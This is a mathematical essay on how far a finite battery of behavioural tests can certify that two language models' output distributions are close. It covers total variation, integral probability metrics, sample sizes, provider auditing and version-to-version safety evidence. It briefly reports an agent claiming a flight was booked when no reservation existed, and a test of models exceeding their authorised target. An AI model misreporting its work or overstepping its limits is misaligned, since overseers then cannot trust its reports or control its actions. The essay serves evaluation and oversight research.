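# Behavioural test suites as effects: when a finite evaluation battery can certify that two models' output distributions are close

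## Output distributions, tests and what it means to certify closeness

An evaluation battery is a fixed list of tests that people run on an AI model to find out how it behaves. Developers run batteries before they release a model, and outside auditors run them on models they can reach only through a paid service. Very often they want to compare two models. A developer may want to know whether this month's version still behaves like last month's, or a customer may want to know whether the model answering is the one they paid for. If two models score almost the same on every test in the battery, whether they also behave almost the same on everything else depends heavily on what the evaluator already knows about them. Stating this mathematical question precisely takes a few definitions, most of them standard in probability theory.

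### Models as maps from prompts to distributions

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes. Two runs on the same prompt therefore often give different responses. To compare two models on a fixed prompt, we compare their *output distributions*, the probabilities they give to each possible response. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, write $P(\cdot \mid x)$ for one model's output distribution on the prompt $x$ and $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ for the other's. A model is then a map from prompts to distributions. When the prompt is fixed, we write just $P$ and $Q$.

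With a limit on length, the number of possible responses is finite but far too large for anyone to write $P$ down as a table. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and Gao and colleagues mention 250 tokens as a common length for longer answers. Together these give about $10^{1277}$ possible responses, nearly all of which have negligible probability.

The map depends on more than the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. *API-TAIL* (2026), a TokenRhythm Technologies paper on auditing providers, lists other things that change it: the sampling temperature (which sharpens or flattens the probabilities), rules that cut off unlikely tokens, repetition penalties, and a default system prompt that the user never sees. Two services can therefore run identical weights and still have noticeably different output distributions.

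An agent is a model that works over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. It is also a map from prompts to distributions if we take the task as the prompt and the whole transcript as the response. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a *transcript* as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The distribution now depends on both the model and its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls, and the environment has to start in the same state for both agents being compared. The transcript may also omit the outcome an evaluator cares about. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent can end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. An evaluator who cares about the reservation should count the database's final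 state as part of the response.

### Tests, pass rates and benchmark scores

A *test* gives each response a number from 0 to 1, which can be read as the response's chance of passing. A *yes-no test*, such as checking whether a program compiles, gives only 0 or 1. Values in between arise when the grader is random. For example, if a second language model judges politeness and approves a particular reply on seven readings out of ten, the test gives that reply 0.7. Anthropic counts this randomness among the weaknesses of model-based graders. It adds noise to the measurements, but in principle it does not invalidate a comparison of two models as long as the same grader judges both.

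The *pass rate* of a test $t$ under $P$ is its expected value,

$$\sum_y P(y)\,t(y).$$

*Distances between States and between Predicates* (Jacobs and Westerbaan, 2019) uses names from logic and quantum theory for the same objects. There, a test is a *predicate*, or an *effect* in the quantum setting; a yes-no test is a *sharp predicate*; and the pass rate is the *validity* of the predicate. A *battery* is a list of $m$ tests $t_1, \dots, t_m$, each with the prompt $x_i$ on which the evaluator runs it.

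Benchmark reports usually give a single score, the average of the pass rates on, say, 500 questions. This score is also the pass rate of a single test that picks one of the 500 questions at random, lets the model respond, and applies that question's grader. So a report that gives one number per benchmark has only as many tests as benchmarks, however many questions each contains. Averaging hides which questions a model solves, so a model that always solves only the first 250 questions and one that always solves only the last 250 both score 50%.

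Even without averaging, a pass rate is a coarse summary. Gao and colleagues used the coding benchmark HumanEval to compare Llama 3.1 8B, as served by the company Perplexity, with a heavily compressed copy of the same model. The two had nearly equal accuracy, even though one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two output distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

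$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no response in common. As a simplified example, a prompt that asks for medical advice might have only three possible responses.

| Response | P | Q | P − Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the question | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Refuses | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Asks for more details | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

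The absolute differences add up to 0.4, so the TV is 0.2. Take any test, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the values it gives to the answer, the refusal and the request for details. Its pass rates under the two models differ by $0.2(b-c)$. Since $b$ and $c$ lie between 0 and 1, the gap is never larger than 0.2, and the yes-no test that passes only refusals reaches 0.2. The test that passes only answers has the same pass rate under both models, so it does not detect the difference.

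Jacobs and Westerbaan prove that, in general, TV equals the largest difference in pass rate over all possible tests, and that some yes-no test always attains it. One such test passes exactly those responses to which $P$ gives more probability than $Q$ does. TV includes a factor of one half because both distributions add up to 1, so $P$'s total surplus on some responses equals its total shortfall on others, and the sum of absolute differences counts both.

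This makes TV a very strict standard. If the TV on a prompt is at most 0.01, then every property of the response, even one nobody has thought to test for, differs in frequency by at most one percentage point between the two models.

The guarantee covers only a single response, though. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. An agent that succeeds in 80% of trials has about a 51% chance, so a gap of five points on one trial grows to about nine points over three. In general, the TV between two batches of $k$ independent responses is at most $k$ times the TV for a single response, so a small TV for one response may guarantee little about a batch of a million.

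### Closeness over many prompts

Users send many different prompts, and there are two natural ways to combine the total variation (TV) distances between two models on each prompt into one number.

*Worst-prompt closeness* takes the largest TV over all prompts. This is an instance of what Jacobs and Westerbaan call the supremum distance between two functions, here the two models.

*Average-prompt closeness* takes the mean TV when the prompt comes from some distribution $\pi$. The choice of most practical interest is the *deployment distribution*, the distribution of prompts that a model meets in use. Gao and colleagues set up their comparison in a slightly different way, by drawing a prompt from $\pi$, drawing a response, and comparing the distributions of the resulting pairs. For TV this comes to the same thing, because the factor $\pi(x)$ moves out of the absolute value:

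$$\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\bigl|\pi(x)P(y\mid x)-\pi(x)Q(y\mid x)\bigr| = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\mathrm{TV}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid x),Q(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

The average TV across prompts never exceeds the worst-prompt TV and can be far below it. Suppose two models have identical output distributions except when the prompt contains a certain phrase, which happens once in 10,000 requests. On those prompts, they have no response in common. Their average TV is 0.0001 and their worst-prompt TV is 1. The models are practically interchangeable for an ordinary user, but someone who searches for the phrase and finds it will get different responses from them.

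A small average TV limits how common large differences can be. If the average is 0.001, prompts on which the TV is 0.1 or more make up at most 1% of the traffic. But this limit holds only for the $\pi$ used in the average, and the TV could be large on prompts to which $\pi$ gives no weight. In the audits by Gao and colleagues, each $\pi$ covered 20 or 25 prompts, and prompts about coding and general instructions exposed more differences than prompts to continue a Wikipedia paragraph.

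### The question, and what counts as a certificate

Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the two models' pass rates on the $i$-th test of a battery. The evaluator knows that $|p_i - q_i| \le d$ for all $m$ tests. What upper bound on TV follows, and under which assumptions? (The largest of the $m$ gaps is itself a kind of distance between models, a member of the family that probability theorists call integral probability metrics.)

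Conversely, if the TV is at most $\varepsilon$ on every tested prompt, no gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, so a single large gap proves that two models are far apart. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Taken at face value, those rates imply that the average TV between the two on that test's prompts is at least 0.48. Matching scores on other tests cannot lower this average.

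Going from small gaps to a small TV requires an assumption about which models are possible. Call the set of models that the evaluator allows for the *model class* $\mathcal{M}$, and let $D$ be whichever TV is at stake: on one prompt, on the worst prompt or on average. The best bound that anyone can draw from the battery is

$$\varepsilon(d)=\sup\{\,D(P,Q) : P,Q\in\mathcal{M},\ |p_i-q_i|\le d \text{ for all } i\,\},$$

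the largest distance between any two models in the class that the battery leaves within $d$ of each other.

We can compute $\varepsilon$ for the three-response example. Let $\mathcal{M}$ contain every distribution over the three responses, and let the battery consist of one test that passes answers. If one model always refuses and the other always asks for details, both have a pass rate of 0, but their TV is 1. So $\varepsilon(0)=1$, and even perfect agreement on the battery cannot certify closeness. Now add a second test that passes refusals. If both gaps are at most $d$, the probability of the third response can differ by at most $2d$, and the TV is also at most $2d$. The distributions $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$ and $(0.5-d,\ 0.5-d,\ 2d)$ attain this bound for $d$ up to one half. Two tests suffice here only because the evaluator assumed that there were three responses. The same method would take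 about $10^{1277}$ tests for a real model.

A *certificate* is an upper bound on a stated distance that holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions. The assumptions are chiefly the model class and, for an average, the distribution of prompts. The confidence level is needed because evaluators can only estimate $p_i$ and $q_i$ from samples. If a test has a true pass rate of 50%, an estimate from 100 trials has a standard error of five percentage points, so $d$ has to include an allowance for sampling error. Passing a statistical test that limits only false alarms, as most provider audits do, does not certify closeness. Such a test limits the chance of accusing an honest provider, but a dishonest one may still pass because the sample was too small.

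### Two reasons to want one

The first practical reason is to check what a provider serves. A company that rents out access to a model can save money by altering it, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 served a different distribution from the weights Meta had released. *API-TAIL* deals with providers who alter only part of the service, sending a fraction $\rho$ of requests to a cheaper model. If $R$ is the cheaper model's output distribution, the customer receives $(1-\rho)P+\rho R$, whose TV from $P$ is $\rho\,\mathrm{TV}(P,R)$. If the provider swaps one request in ten, this distance is at most 0.1, so a certificate must be tighter than that to rule out the swap. For agents, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the distributions of tool calls,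 since many serving systems discard the text when a model calls a tool.

An honest provider can be far from the reference in TV if it runs the right weights at an unusual temperature, while a provider that cheats on 1% of requests is close. Whether a customer should prefer a certificate of closeness or proof of identity depends on what they are paying for.

The second reason is to carry safety evidence from one version of a model to the next. Any update can invalidate the evidence behind a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes, as one remedy, arguing for "version-to-version safety parity". Developers already have batteries for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for an October update of two models, has sections on jailbreaks (prompts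 that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations, obeying restrictions and "Blocker Deception", among others. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published six weeks later, also includes "Blocker Deception".

European regulation gives such comparisons some weight. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models, for which developers can skip independent external evaluation. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also foresee no materially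 different risk scenario, and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The benchmark condition is one-sided because a less capable model is acceptable. TV also counts improvements as differences, so a TV certificate would be stronger than this purpose needs.

The certificate would also have to be very tight. Suppose the old version does something harmful in at most 1 of every 1,000 requests from the deployment distribution, and the certificate bounds the average TV between the versions by 0.01. Then the new version does the harmful thing in at most 11 of every 1,000, and 10 of those 11 come from the TV bound. Evidence that a behaviour is rare in the old version therefore applies to the new version only if the bound on TV is about as small as the rate of that behaviour.

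The bounds on successive updates also add up. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which discusses robots that improve themselves, warns that a bound for one round of changes is not a lifetime guarantee. After ten updates, each within a TV distance of 0.01 from the one before, the current model may be 0.1 away from the version that had the full safety assessment.

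## How a family of tests defines a distance between distributions

A family of tests defines a distance between two models' output distributions, which is the largest absolute difference between the models' pass rates on any test in the family. If the family contains every possible test, this distance is the total variation distance (TV). If it contains only the $m$ tests of a battery, it is the *battery distance*, which an evaluator can measure. How well the battery distance approximates TV depends on what we lose by leaving out the other tests. A battery also covers some tests that are never run, and we can identify exactly which ones.

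### Distributions judged by tests, and tests judged by distributions

Write $P(t)$ for the pass rate of the test $t$ under the distribution $P$. Jacobs and Westerbaan get two distances out of this one quantity. To compare two distributions, they look for the test on which the distributions differ most. To compare two tests, they look for the distribution on which the tests differ most:

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{t}\,|P(t)-Q(t)|,\qquad d(s,t)=\sup_{P}\,|P(s)-P(t)|.$$

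They call $d(P,Q)$ the *validity distance*. Physicists call distributions "states" and tests "effects", so this symmetry goes by the name of state-effect duality.

The distance between two tests $s$ and $t$ is easy to compute because it equals their largest disagreement on any single response, $\max_y |s(y)-t(y)|$. Their pass rates under $P$ differ by at most a weighted average of their disagreements, which cannot exceed the largest one. The difference equals this maximum for a model that always gives the response on which $s$ and $t$ disagree most.

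For example, suppose an evaluator replaces a slow politeness grader with a faster one. The two graders disagree by at most 0.02 on ordinary replies and by 0.6 on sarcastic ones. If the current model is sarcastic once in a thousand replies, the swap changes its pass rate by at most about 0.021. But the distance between the graders is 0.6, because another model could be sarcastic all the time. If two graders differ by at most $\delta$ on every response, swapping them changes each model's pass rate by at most $\delta$ and the gap between two models by at most $2\delta$.

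In both formulas, the worst case occurs at an extreme point, meaning one that is not a mixture of other points. This is because a pass rate is linear in the distribution and in the test, and a linear function on a set closed under mixing reaches its maximum at such a point. The extreme distributions are the models that always give the same response, and the extreme tests are the yes-no tests.

### The test that attains total variation

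In symbols, the theorem of Jacobs and Westerbaan that some yes-no test attains TV is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{t}\,|P(t)-Q(t)|=\max_{U}\,\bigl(P(U)-Q(U)\bigr),$$

where $U$ runs over all sets of responses, or equivalently over all yes-no tests. For the proof, let $A$ be the set of responses to which $P$ gives more probability than $Q$ does. $P$'s surplus on $A$ equals its shortfall everywhere else:

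$$\sum_{y\in A}\bigl(P(y)-Q(y)\bigr)=\sum_{y\notin A}\bigl(Q(y)-P(y)\bigr).$$

TV is half the sum of these two equal amounts, so $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=P(A)-Q(A)$, which is the gap on the yes-no test that passes exactly the responses in $A$.

No other test has a larger gap. For any $t$,

$$P(t)-Q(t)=\sum_{y\in A}\bigl(P(y)-Q(y)\bigr)t(y)-\sum_{y\notin A}\bigl(Q(y)-P(y)\bigr)t(y).$$

The sum over $y\notin A$ is never negative, so dropping it can only increase the right-hand side. The remaining sum is at most $P(A)-Q(A)$, because $t(y)\le 1$. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives the same bound for $Q(t)-P(t)$, which completes the proof.

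The argument also shows that the best test is almost unique. To reach TV, a test must give 1 to every response that $P$ favours and 0 to every response that $Q$ favours (or the reverse). The test's value can be chosen freely only where the two probabilities are equal, as they were for answers in the medical example.

So the best test depends on both models. To write it, an evaluator would have to know which model is more likely to produce each response. Evaluators write batteries in advance, so a battery contains the best test for a particular pair only if they guessed well how the two models would differ.

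We can also read these distances as success rates in a guessing game. Someone flips a fair coin, draws one response from $P$ or from $Q$ accordingly, and asks a judge which model wrote it. A judge who says "$P$" whenever the response passes $t$ is right with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl(P(t)-Q(t)\bigr).$$

The best possible judge is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$. In the medical example TV is 0.2, so this probability is 60%. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves a general version for judges restricted to a family of rules. If the battery distance is 0.02, a judge who sees only the result of one test in the battery is right at most 51% of the time.

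Jacobs and Westerbaan also prove the theorem for quantum theory, where the *trace distance* replaces TV. A laboratory that can make only some measurements is in much the same position as an evaluator with a fixed battery.

### What the adjunction adds

Jacobs and Westerbaan fit this duality into an *adjunction*, category theory's term for a matched pair of translations between two kinds of structure. Distributions form a *convex set*, meaning that we can mix two of them by flipping a coin to decide which model responds. Tests form an *effect module*, meaning that we can swap pass and fail, scale a test down by a factor between 0 and 1, and add two tests as long as their sum never exceeds 1. To translate in either direction, we take all the maps from one structure to the interval [0, 1] that preserve its operations.

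When the set of possible responses is finite, a distribution and its pass rates on all tests determine each other, and so do a test and its pass rates on all distributions. Suppose we give every test a number from 0 to 1, so that the test that passes everything gets 1 and the numbers add and scale whenever the tests do. Then the numbers are the pass rates of exactly one distribution $P$, where $P(y)$ is the number given to the test that passes only $y$. These values add up to 1, and they determine the rest because every other test is a sum of scaled-down single-response tests. Similarly, suppose we give every distribution a number from 0 to 1, so that a mixture of two distributions gets the same mixture of their numbers. Then the numbers are the pass rates of exactly one test, whose value at $y$ is the number given to the distribution that always gives $y$.

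A complete list of a model's pass rates on a prompt fully describes its behaviour on that prompt. But a list of $m$ pass rates usually fits many distributions, and the adjunction does not determine which one is the model's.

A measurement can be the pass rate of a test on a single response only if a mixture of two models scores the corresponding weighted average of their scores. The probability that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical, a natural measure of how repetitive a model is, fails this condition. A model that always answers "yes" scores 1, and so does a model that always answers "no", but an even mixture of the two scores one half instead of 1.

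A test can also read two responses at once. *Graph-based Discriminators* (Livni and Mansour, 2019) shows that such tests are more powerful than tests that read one response. The paper measures the richness of a family of yes-no tests by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of responses that the family can divide into passes and fails in every possible way. When there are infinitely many possible responses, the paper constructs a single pair test that separates distributions these families miss. For any family of single-response tests with bounded VC dimension and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there are two distributions whose pass rates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every test in the family but by at least one quarter on the pair test. This applies to every finite battery of single-response tests, because a finite family has bounded VC dimension.

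This is consistent with the theorem about TV. The TV between pairs of responses is at most twice the TV between single responses, so the two distributions have a TV of at least one eighth. Some single-response test therefore separates them, but it lies outside the family.

### Integral probability metrics

The recipe works equally well with functions that are not tests. For any family $\mathcal F$ of real-valued functions, define

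$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\bigl|\mathbb E_P f-\mathbb E_Q f\bigr|,$$

the largest difference in expected value over the family. Zolotarev (1983), in *Probability metrics*, reviewed the early theory, in which these distances went by the name of metrics with a ζ-structure. Müller (1997), in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, introduced the name that stuck, *integral probability metric*. Agrawal and Horel (2021), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, describe it as the largest difference in expectation we can achieve by "observing" two random variables through a function from the family.

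| Family | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| All tests, or just all yes-no tests | Total variation |
| All functions with values from −1 to 1 | Twice the total variation |
| Functions that never change by more than the distance between responses | Kantorovich, also called Wasserstein or earth mover's |
| Functions of size at most 1 in the space that a kernel defines | Maximum mean discrepancy |
| For numerical responses, tests of the form "at least $c$" | Kolmogorov |
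| The $m$ tests of a battery | Battery distance |

Müller uses a total variation that runs up to 2 rather than 1, as do Sriperumbudur and colleagues, so we have to halve their values before comparing them with ours.

The **Kantorovich distance** requires a distance between individual responses. For responses of up to 1,000 characters, we can use the number of characters we must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, divided by 1,000. The family consists of the functions whose values on any two responses differ by at most the distance between those responses. Equivalently, if we picture $P$ as piles of earth, one for each response, the Kantorovich distance is the smallest average distance we have to move the earth to turn $P$ into $Q$.

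A small Kantorovich distance is reassuring only if responses that are close together are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. If $P$ always ends its answer with a full stop and $Q$ always gives the same answer without one, their TV is 1 and their Kantorovich distance is 0.001, and the smaller value seems right. If $P$ instead always writes "Do take it with alcohol" and $Q$ always writes "Do not take it with alcohol", TV is again 1 and the Kantorovich distance is only 0.004. A safety test that passes only the warning jumps from 0 to 1 between responses that are 0.004 apart, so it doesn't belong to the family.

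When no two responses are more than 1 apart, as here, the Kantorovich distance never exceeds TV. If any two different responses are also at least $\delta$ apart, multiplying any test by $\delta$ gives a function in the family, so TV is at most the Kantorovich distance divided by $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, this bound is 1000 times the Kantorovich distance, which makes it nearly useless. If we set the distance between any two different responses to 1, every test belongs to the family and the Kantorovich distance equals TV.

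**Maximum mean discrepancy.** A *kernel* $k(y,z)$ is a score for how similar two responses are. Each kernel defines a space of functions with its own notion of size (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space), and the family contains all functions of size at most 1. Nobody has to search through this family, since the supremum has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(Y,Z)+\mathbb E\,k(Z,Z'),$$

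with $Y,Y'$ drawn independently from $P$ and $Z,Z'$ from $Q$. An evaluator only has to average similarities within and between the two sets of responses, which makes the method attractive for auditing language models.

Whether MMD can detect every difference between distributions depends on the kernel. Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* that a kernel is *characteristic* exactly when its MMD is zero only for equal distributions. On a finite set of responses, the kernel that gives 1 to identical responses and 0 to different ones is characteristic, and its MMD is the square root of $\sum_y (P(y)-Q(y))^2$.

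Even then, the distance can be small when the TV is large. Let $P$ be uniform on a million responses, and $Q$ uniform on half of them. The TV is one half. $P$ and $Q$ differ by one millionth on every response, so the MMD is 0.001. For the family of tests that each pass a single response, which Livni and Mansour use as their example of a small family, the distance is one millionth. Both families detect every difference between distributions, but both distances here are close to zero.

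We accept smaller families because TV is very hard to estimate from samples. If we draw a thousand long answers from a model and then a thousand more from the same model, often no answer appears in both sets. The two samples, treated as distributions, then have a TV of 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that this kind of estimate does not converge to the true TV in general, whereas the corresponding estimates of the Kantorovich distance and MMD do converge to their true values under suitable conditions. For families of yes-no tests, Livni and Mansour give a sample size proportional to the VC dimension, which is $n$ for the family of all yes-no tests on $n$ responses.

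Some common measures of difference cannot be defined from a family of tests in this way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for instance, is an average of a function of the ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that TV is the only non-trivial distance that is both an average of this type and an integral probability metric.

### When different models are at distance zero

Every integral probability metric has most of the properties of an ordinary distance. Any distribution is at distance 0 from itself, and the order of $P$ and $Q$ doesn't matter. The triangle inequality also holds, because the gap between $P$ and $R$ on each test is at most the gap between $P$ and $Q$ plus the gap between $Q$ and $R$, so the same is true of the largest gaps.

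The requirement that only equal distributions are at distance 0 can fail. Müller notes that it holds exactly when the family separates distributions, meaning that for any two different distributions, at least one function in the family has different expected values. Otherwise the distance is only a *pseudometric* (Müller writes "semimetric"). The one-test battery in the medical example gives only a pseudometric because it does not distinguish constant refusals from constant requests for details.

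By the triangle inequality, if $P$ is at distance 0 from $Q$ and $Q$ from $R$, then $P$ is at distance 0 from $R$. The possible models therefore fall into groups whose members have identical pass rates, and the battery distance measures how far apart the groups are.

The obvious remedy is to add tests, but some additions change nothing.

- **Complements.** If $t$ has pass rates $p$ and $q$, the test $1-t$, which exchanges pass and fail, has pass rates $1-p$ and $1-q$. The gap is the same. (Adding all complements does let us drop the absolute value from the definition.)
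- **Mixtures.** If a new test picks test $i$ with probability $w_i$ and applies it, the gap is $\bigl|\sum_i w_i(p_i-q_i)\bigr|$, which cannot exceed the largest individual gap. A benchmark's average score is such a mixture, so it adds nothing to the separate pass rates.
- **Constants.** A test that gives every response the same number has a gap of 0. Adding a constant to an existing test leaves its gap unchanged.

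Müller works out everything that we can add to a family without changing the distance, and calls the result the *maximal generator*. For a finite battery on one prompt, his theorem gives all functions of the form

$$c+\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i t_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^m|\alpha_i|\le 1.$$

This set contains exactly the tests that a battery covers without anyone running them. For any two models at battery distance $d$, the gap on every test in the set is at most $d$. For each test outside the set, some pair of distributions has a gap on that test larger than their battery distance.

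The gap on a test outside the set may still have a weaker bound. If $s=c+\sum_i\alpha_i t_i$ and the absolute values $|\alpha_i|$ add up to $K$, the gap on $s$ is at most $Kd$. Chen and colleagues use the same idea for general families, and their *minimal stretch* is the smallest factor by which we must enlarge the maximal generator to include a given function. In the medical example, with one test that passes answers and another that passes refusals, the test for requests for details is $1-t_1-t_2$, so $K=2$, which gives the earlier bound of $2d$ on the third response. An evaluator can bound any property that the battery does not test directly in this way, provided it is a linear combination of the tests. The bound is looser when $K$ is larger, and with $K=40$ a battery distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.4.

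"Passes both $t_1$ and $t_2$" corresponds to the product $t_1t_2$, which is usually not a linear combination of this kind. The separate pass rates of $t_1$ and $t_2$ do not determine how often the same response passes both.

### Separate pass rates and joint verdicts

An evaluator who applies all $m$ yes-no tests to every response can keep either the average result of each test or the full row of $m$ verdicts for each response. With the full rows, the evaluator can estimate how often each of the $2^m$ possible patterns of verdicts occurs. We can then compare two models by the total variation distance between their distributions over patterns, which we call the joint-verdict distance.

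It is again an integral probability metric. Its family consists of all tests that depend on a response only through its $m$ verdicts. This includes each test in the battery, and it is part of the family of all tests, so

$$\text{battery distance}\;\le\;\text{joint-verdict distance}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}.$$

The two ends can differ greatly. Suppose responses are three-bit strings, $P$ is uniform on all eight, and $Q$ gives probability one half each to 000 and 111. The battery has three tests, and test $i$ passes a string if its $i$-th bit is 1. Each bit equals 1 with probability one half under both distributions, so all three pass rates match and the battery distance is 0.

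The joint verdicts on a string are just the string itself, so the joint-verdict distance equals the full TV. $P$ gives 1/8 to each of the six strings with mixed bits, where $Q$ gives 0. On 000 and on 111, $Q$ exceeds $P$ by 3/8. Hence

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\left(6\cdot\tfrac18+2\cdot\tfrac38\right)=\tfrac34.$$

By the theorem on TV, the best test passes exactly the strings that are more probable under $P$ than under $Q$, which are the six mixed ones. Its pass rate is 3/4 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$.

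| What the evaluator records | Distance | A test that attains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each bit separately | 0 | Any of the three |
| Any two bits together | 1/2 | "The two bits differ" |
| All three bits together | 3/4 | "The three bits are not all equal" |

Jacobs and Westerbaan study the same construction, but to measure how strongly the parts of a joint distribution depend on each other. They compute the TV distance between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals. In our example, $P$ is the product of $Q$'s marginals. For $n$ bits, the TV distance between them is $1-2^{-(n-1)}$, or 1/2 for two bits and 3/4 for three. With 20 bits it is above 0.999998, while the battery distance is still exactly 0.

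The same thing can happen when the outputs are text instead of bits. Suppose one test checks whether a response contains a refusal, and another checks whether it contains dangerous instructions. Half of model A's responses refuse and give no instructions, and the other half give the instructions without refusing. Half of model B's responses refuse and then give the instructions anyway, and the other half are vague and do neither. Both models score 50% on both tests, but no pair of verdicts occurs for both models, so the joint-verdict distance is 1.

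Keeping the rows requires no extra calls to the model if the evaluator has already applied every test to the same responses. It helps only when several tests are applied to the same response, such as a dozen checks on one agent's transcript. If each test has its own prompt and every prompt starts a fresh conversation, the responses are independent. The probability of any pattern is then a product of the separate pass rates and failure rates, so models with the same pass rate on every test also have the same probability of producing each pattern.

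Estimating the pattern distribution is harder than estimating $m$ averages. Twenty tests have more than a million possible patterns, and most of them may never appear in the sample. An alternative is to record how often each pair of tests passes together, which adds only 190 numbers to the 20 averages. In the three-bit example, these pair frequencies are enough to show that the models differ. But suppose $P$ stays uniform on all eight strings and $Q$ is uniform on the four strings with an even number of 1s. Any two bits are uniform under both distributions, so each test and each pair of tests gives the same result for the two models, even though their TV is one half.

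## What a failed battery and a passed battery establish from samples

The distances defined so far compare true pass rates, but an evaluator has only a limited number of responses from each model. With enough responses, a large gap on one test shows that the models differ. Small gaps on every test establish much less, and many audits establish even less because they use a statistical test that cannot certify agreement.

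### The inequality works in one direction

The tests in a battery are some of all the possible tests, so the largest gap in the battery cannot exceed the largest gap overall:

$$\max_i |p_i-q_i|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}.$$

If the tests use different prompts, TV here means the worst-prompt TV. A gap of 0.12 on a single refusal test proves that TV is at least 0.12, however closely the models agree on every other test. If the largest gap in the battery is 0.01, the inequality implies only that TV is at least 0.01. That gap is an upper bound on the battery distance, but an upper bound on TV also requires an assumption about the model class.

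### How many samples a battery needs

Let $\hat p_i$ be the average result of test $i$ over $n$ independent responses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this average strays from the true pass rate by $s$ or more:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p_i-p_i|\ge s\bigr)\le 2e^{-2ns^2}.$$

It holds for every output distribution and every test with values from 0 to 1, so this step needs no model class.

Suppose the battery has $m=100$ tests and we want all 100 estimated gaps to be within 0.05 of the true gaps, with 95% confidence. A gap is off by at most 0.05 if each of its two pass rates is off by at most 0.025. There are 200 pass rates, and the chance that at least one of them is further off is at most the sum of the individual chances (the *union bound*). So we need

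$$200\cdot 2e^{-2n(0.025)^2}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{that is}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 8000}{2(0.025)^2}=\frac{8.987}{0.00125}\approx 7190.$$

If every test has its own prompt, this comes to 1,438,000 responses in total. If all the tests grade responses to the same prompt, they can share them, and 14,380 are enough. Adding tests is cheap compared with tightening the tolerance:

| Number of tests | Samples per test per model, error 0.05 | Error 0.01 |
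| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,506 | 87,641 |
| 100 | 7,190 | 179,744 |
| 10,000 | 10,874 | 271,848 |

These numbers are somewhat larger than necessary. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference $\hat p_i-\hat q_i$ bounds the probability of an error greater than $t$ by $2e^{-nt^2}$. For 100 tests and an error of 0.05, 3,318 samples suffice.

An evaluator who only wants an upper bound on the battery distance can drop the union bound. The largest observed gap is at least as big as the observed gap on the test with the largest true gap, so it can fall well short of the true maximum only if that one estimate does. With 95% confidence, the battery distance is therefore at most the largest observed gap plus $\sqrt{\ln 20/n}$, which is 0.020 for $n=7190$. Proving a difference does require the union bound, because among 100 tests some gap will look large by luck. At the same sample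 size, the evaluator must subtract 0.034 from the largest observed gap to get a lower bound on TV. If that gap is 0.03, the battery distance is at most about 0.05, and the evaluator has not shown that the models differ.

All of this assumes that responses are independent and that the model does not change during sampling. In their paper on *Ventor-QTest*, a method for auditing hosted models, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) warn that caching, batching and session routing can break independence. If a provider caches answers and reuses them for similar prompts, 7,190 calls may yield far fewer than 7,190 independent draws.

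### Why richer families need more samples

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator chose the tests before seeing the responses. An evaluator who reads the responses first and then writes the test with the biggest gap has in effect searched through every test they might have written, so the union bound must cover all of those tests.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for generative adversarial networks, which train one neural network until a family of other networks, the discriminators, can no longer distinguish its output from real data. The discriminators define an integral probability metric, just as the tests in a battery do. Enlarging the family never shrinks the distance between two distributions, so a larger family discriminates better. But the distance measured on samples reliably estimates the true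 distance only if the family is small enough.

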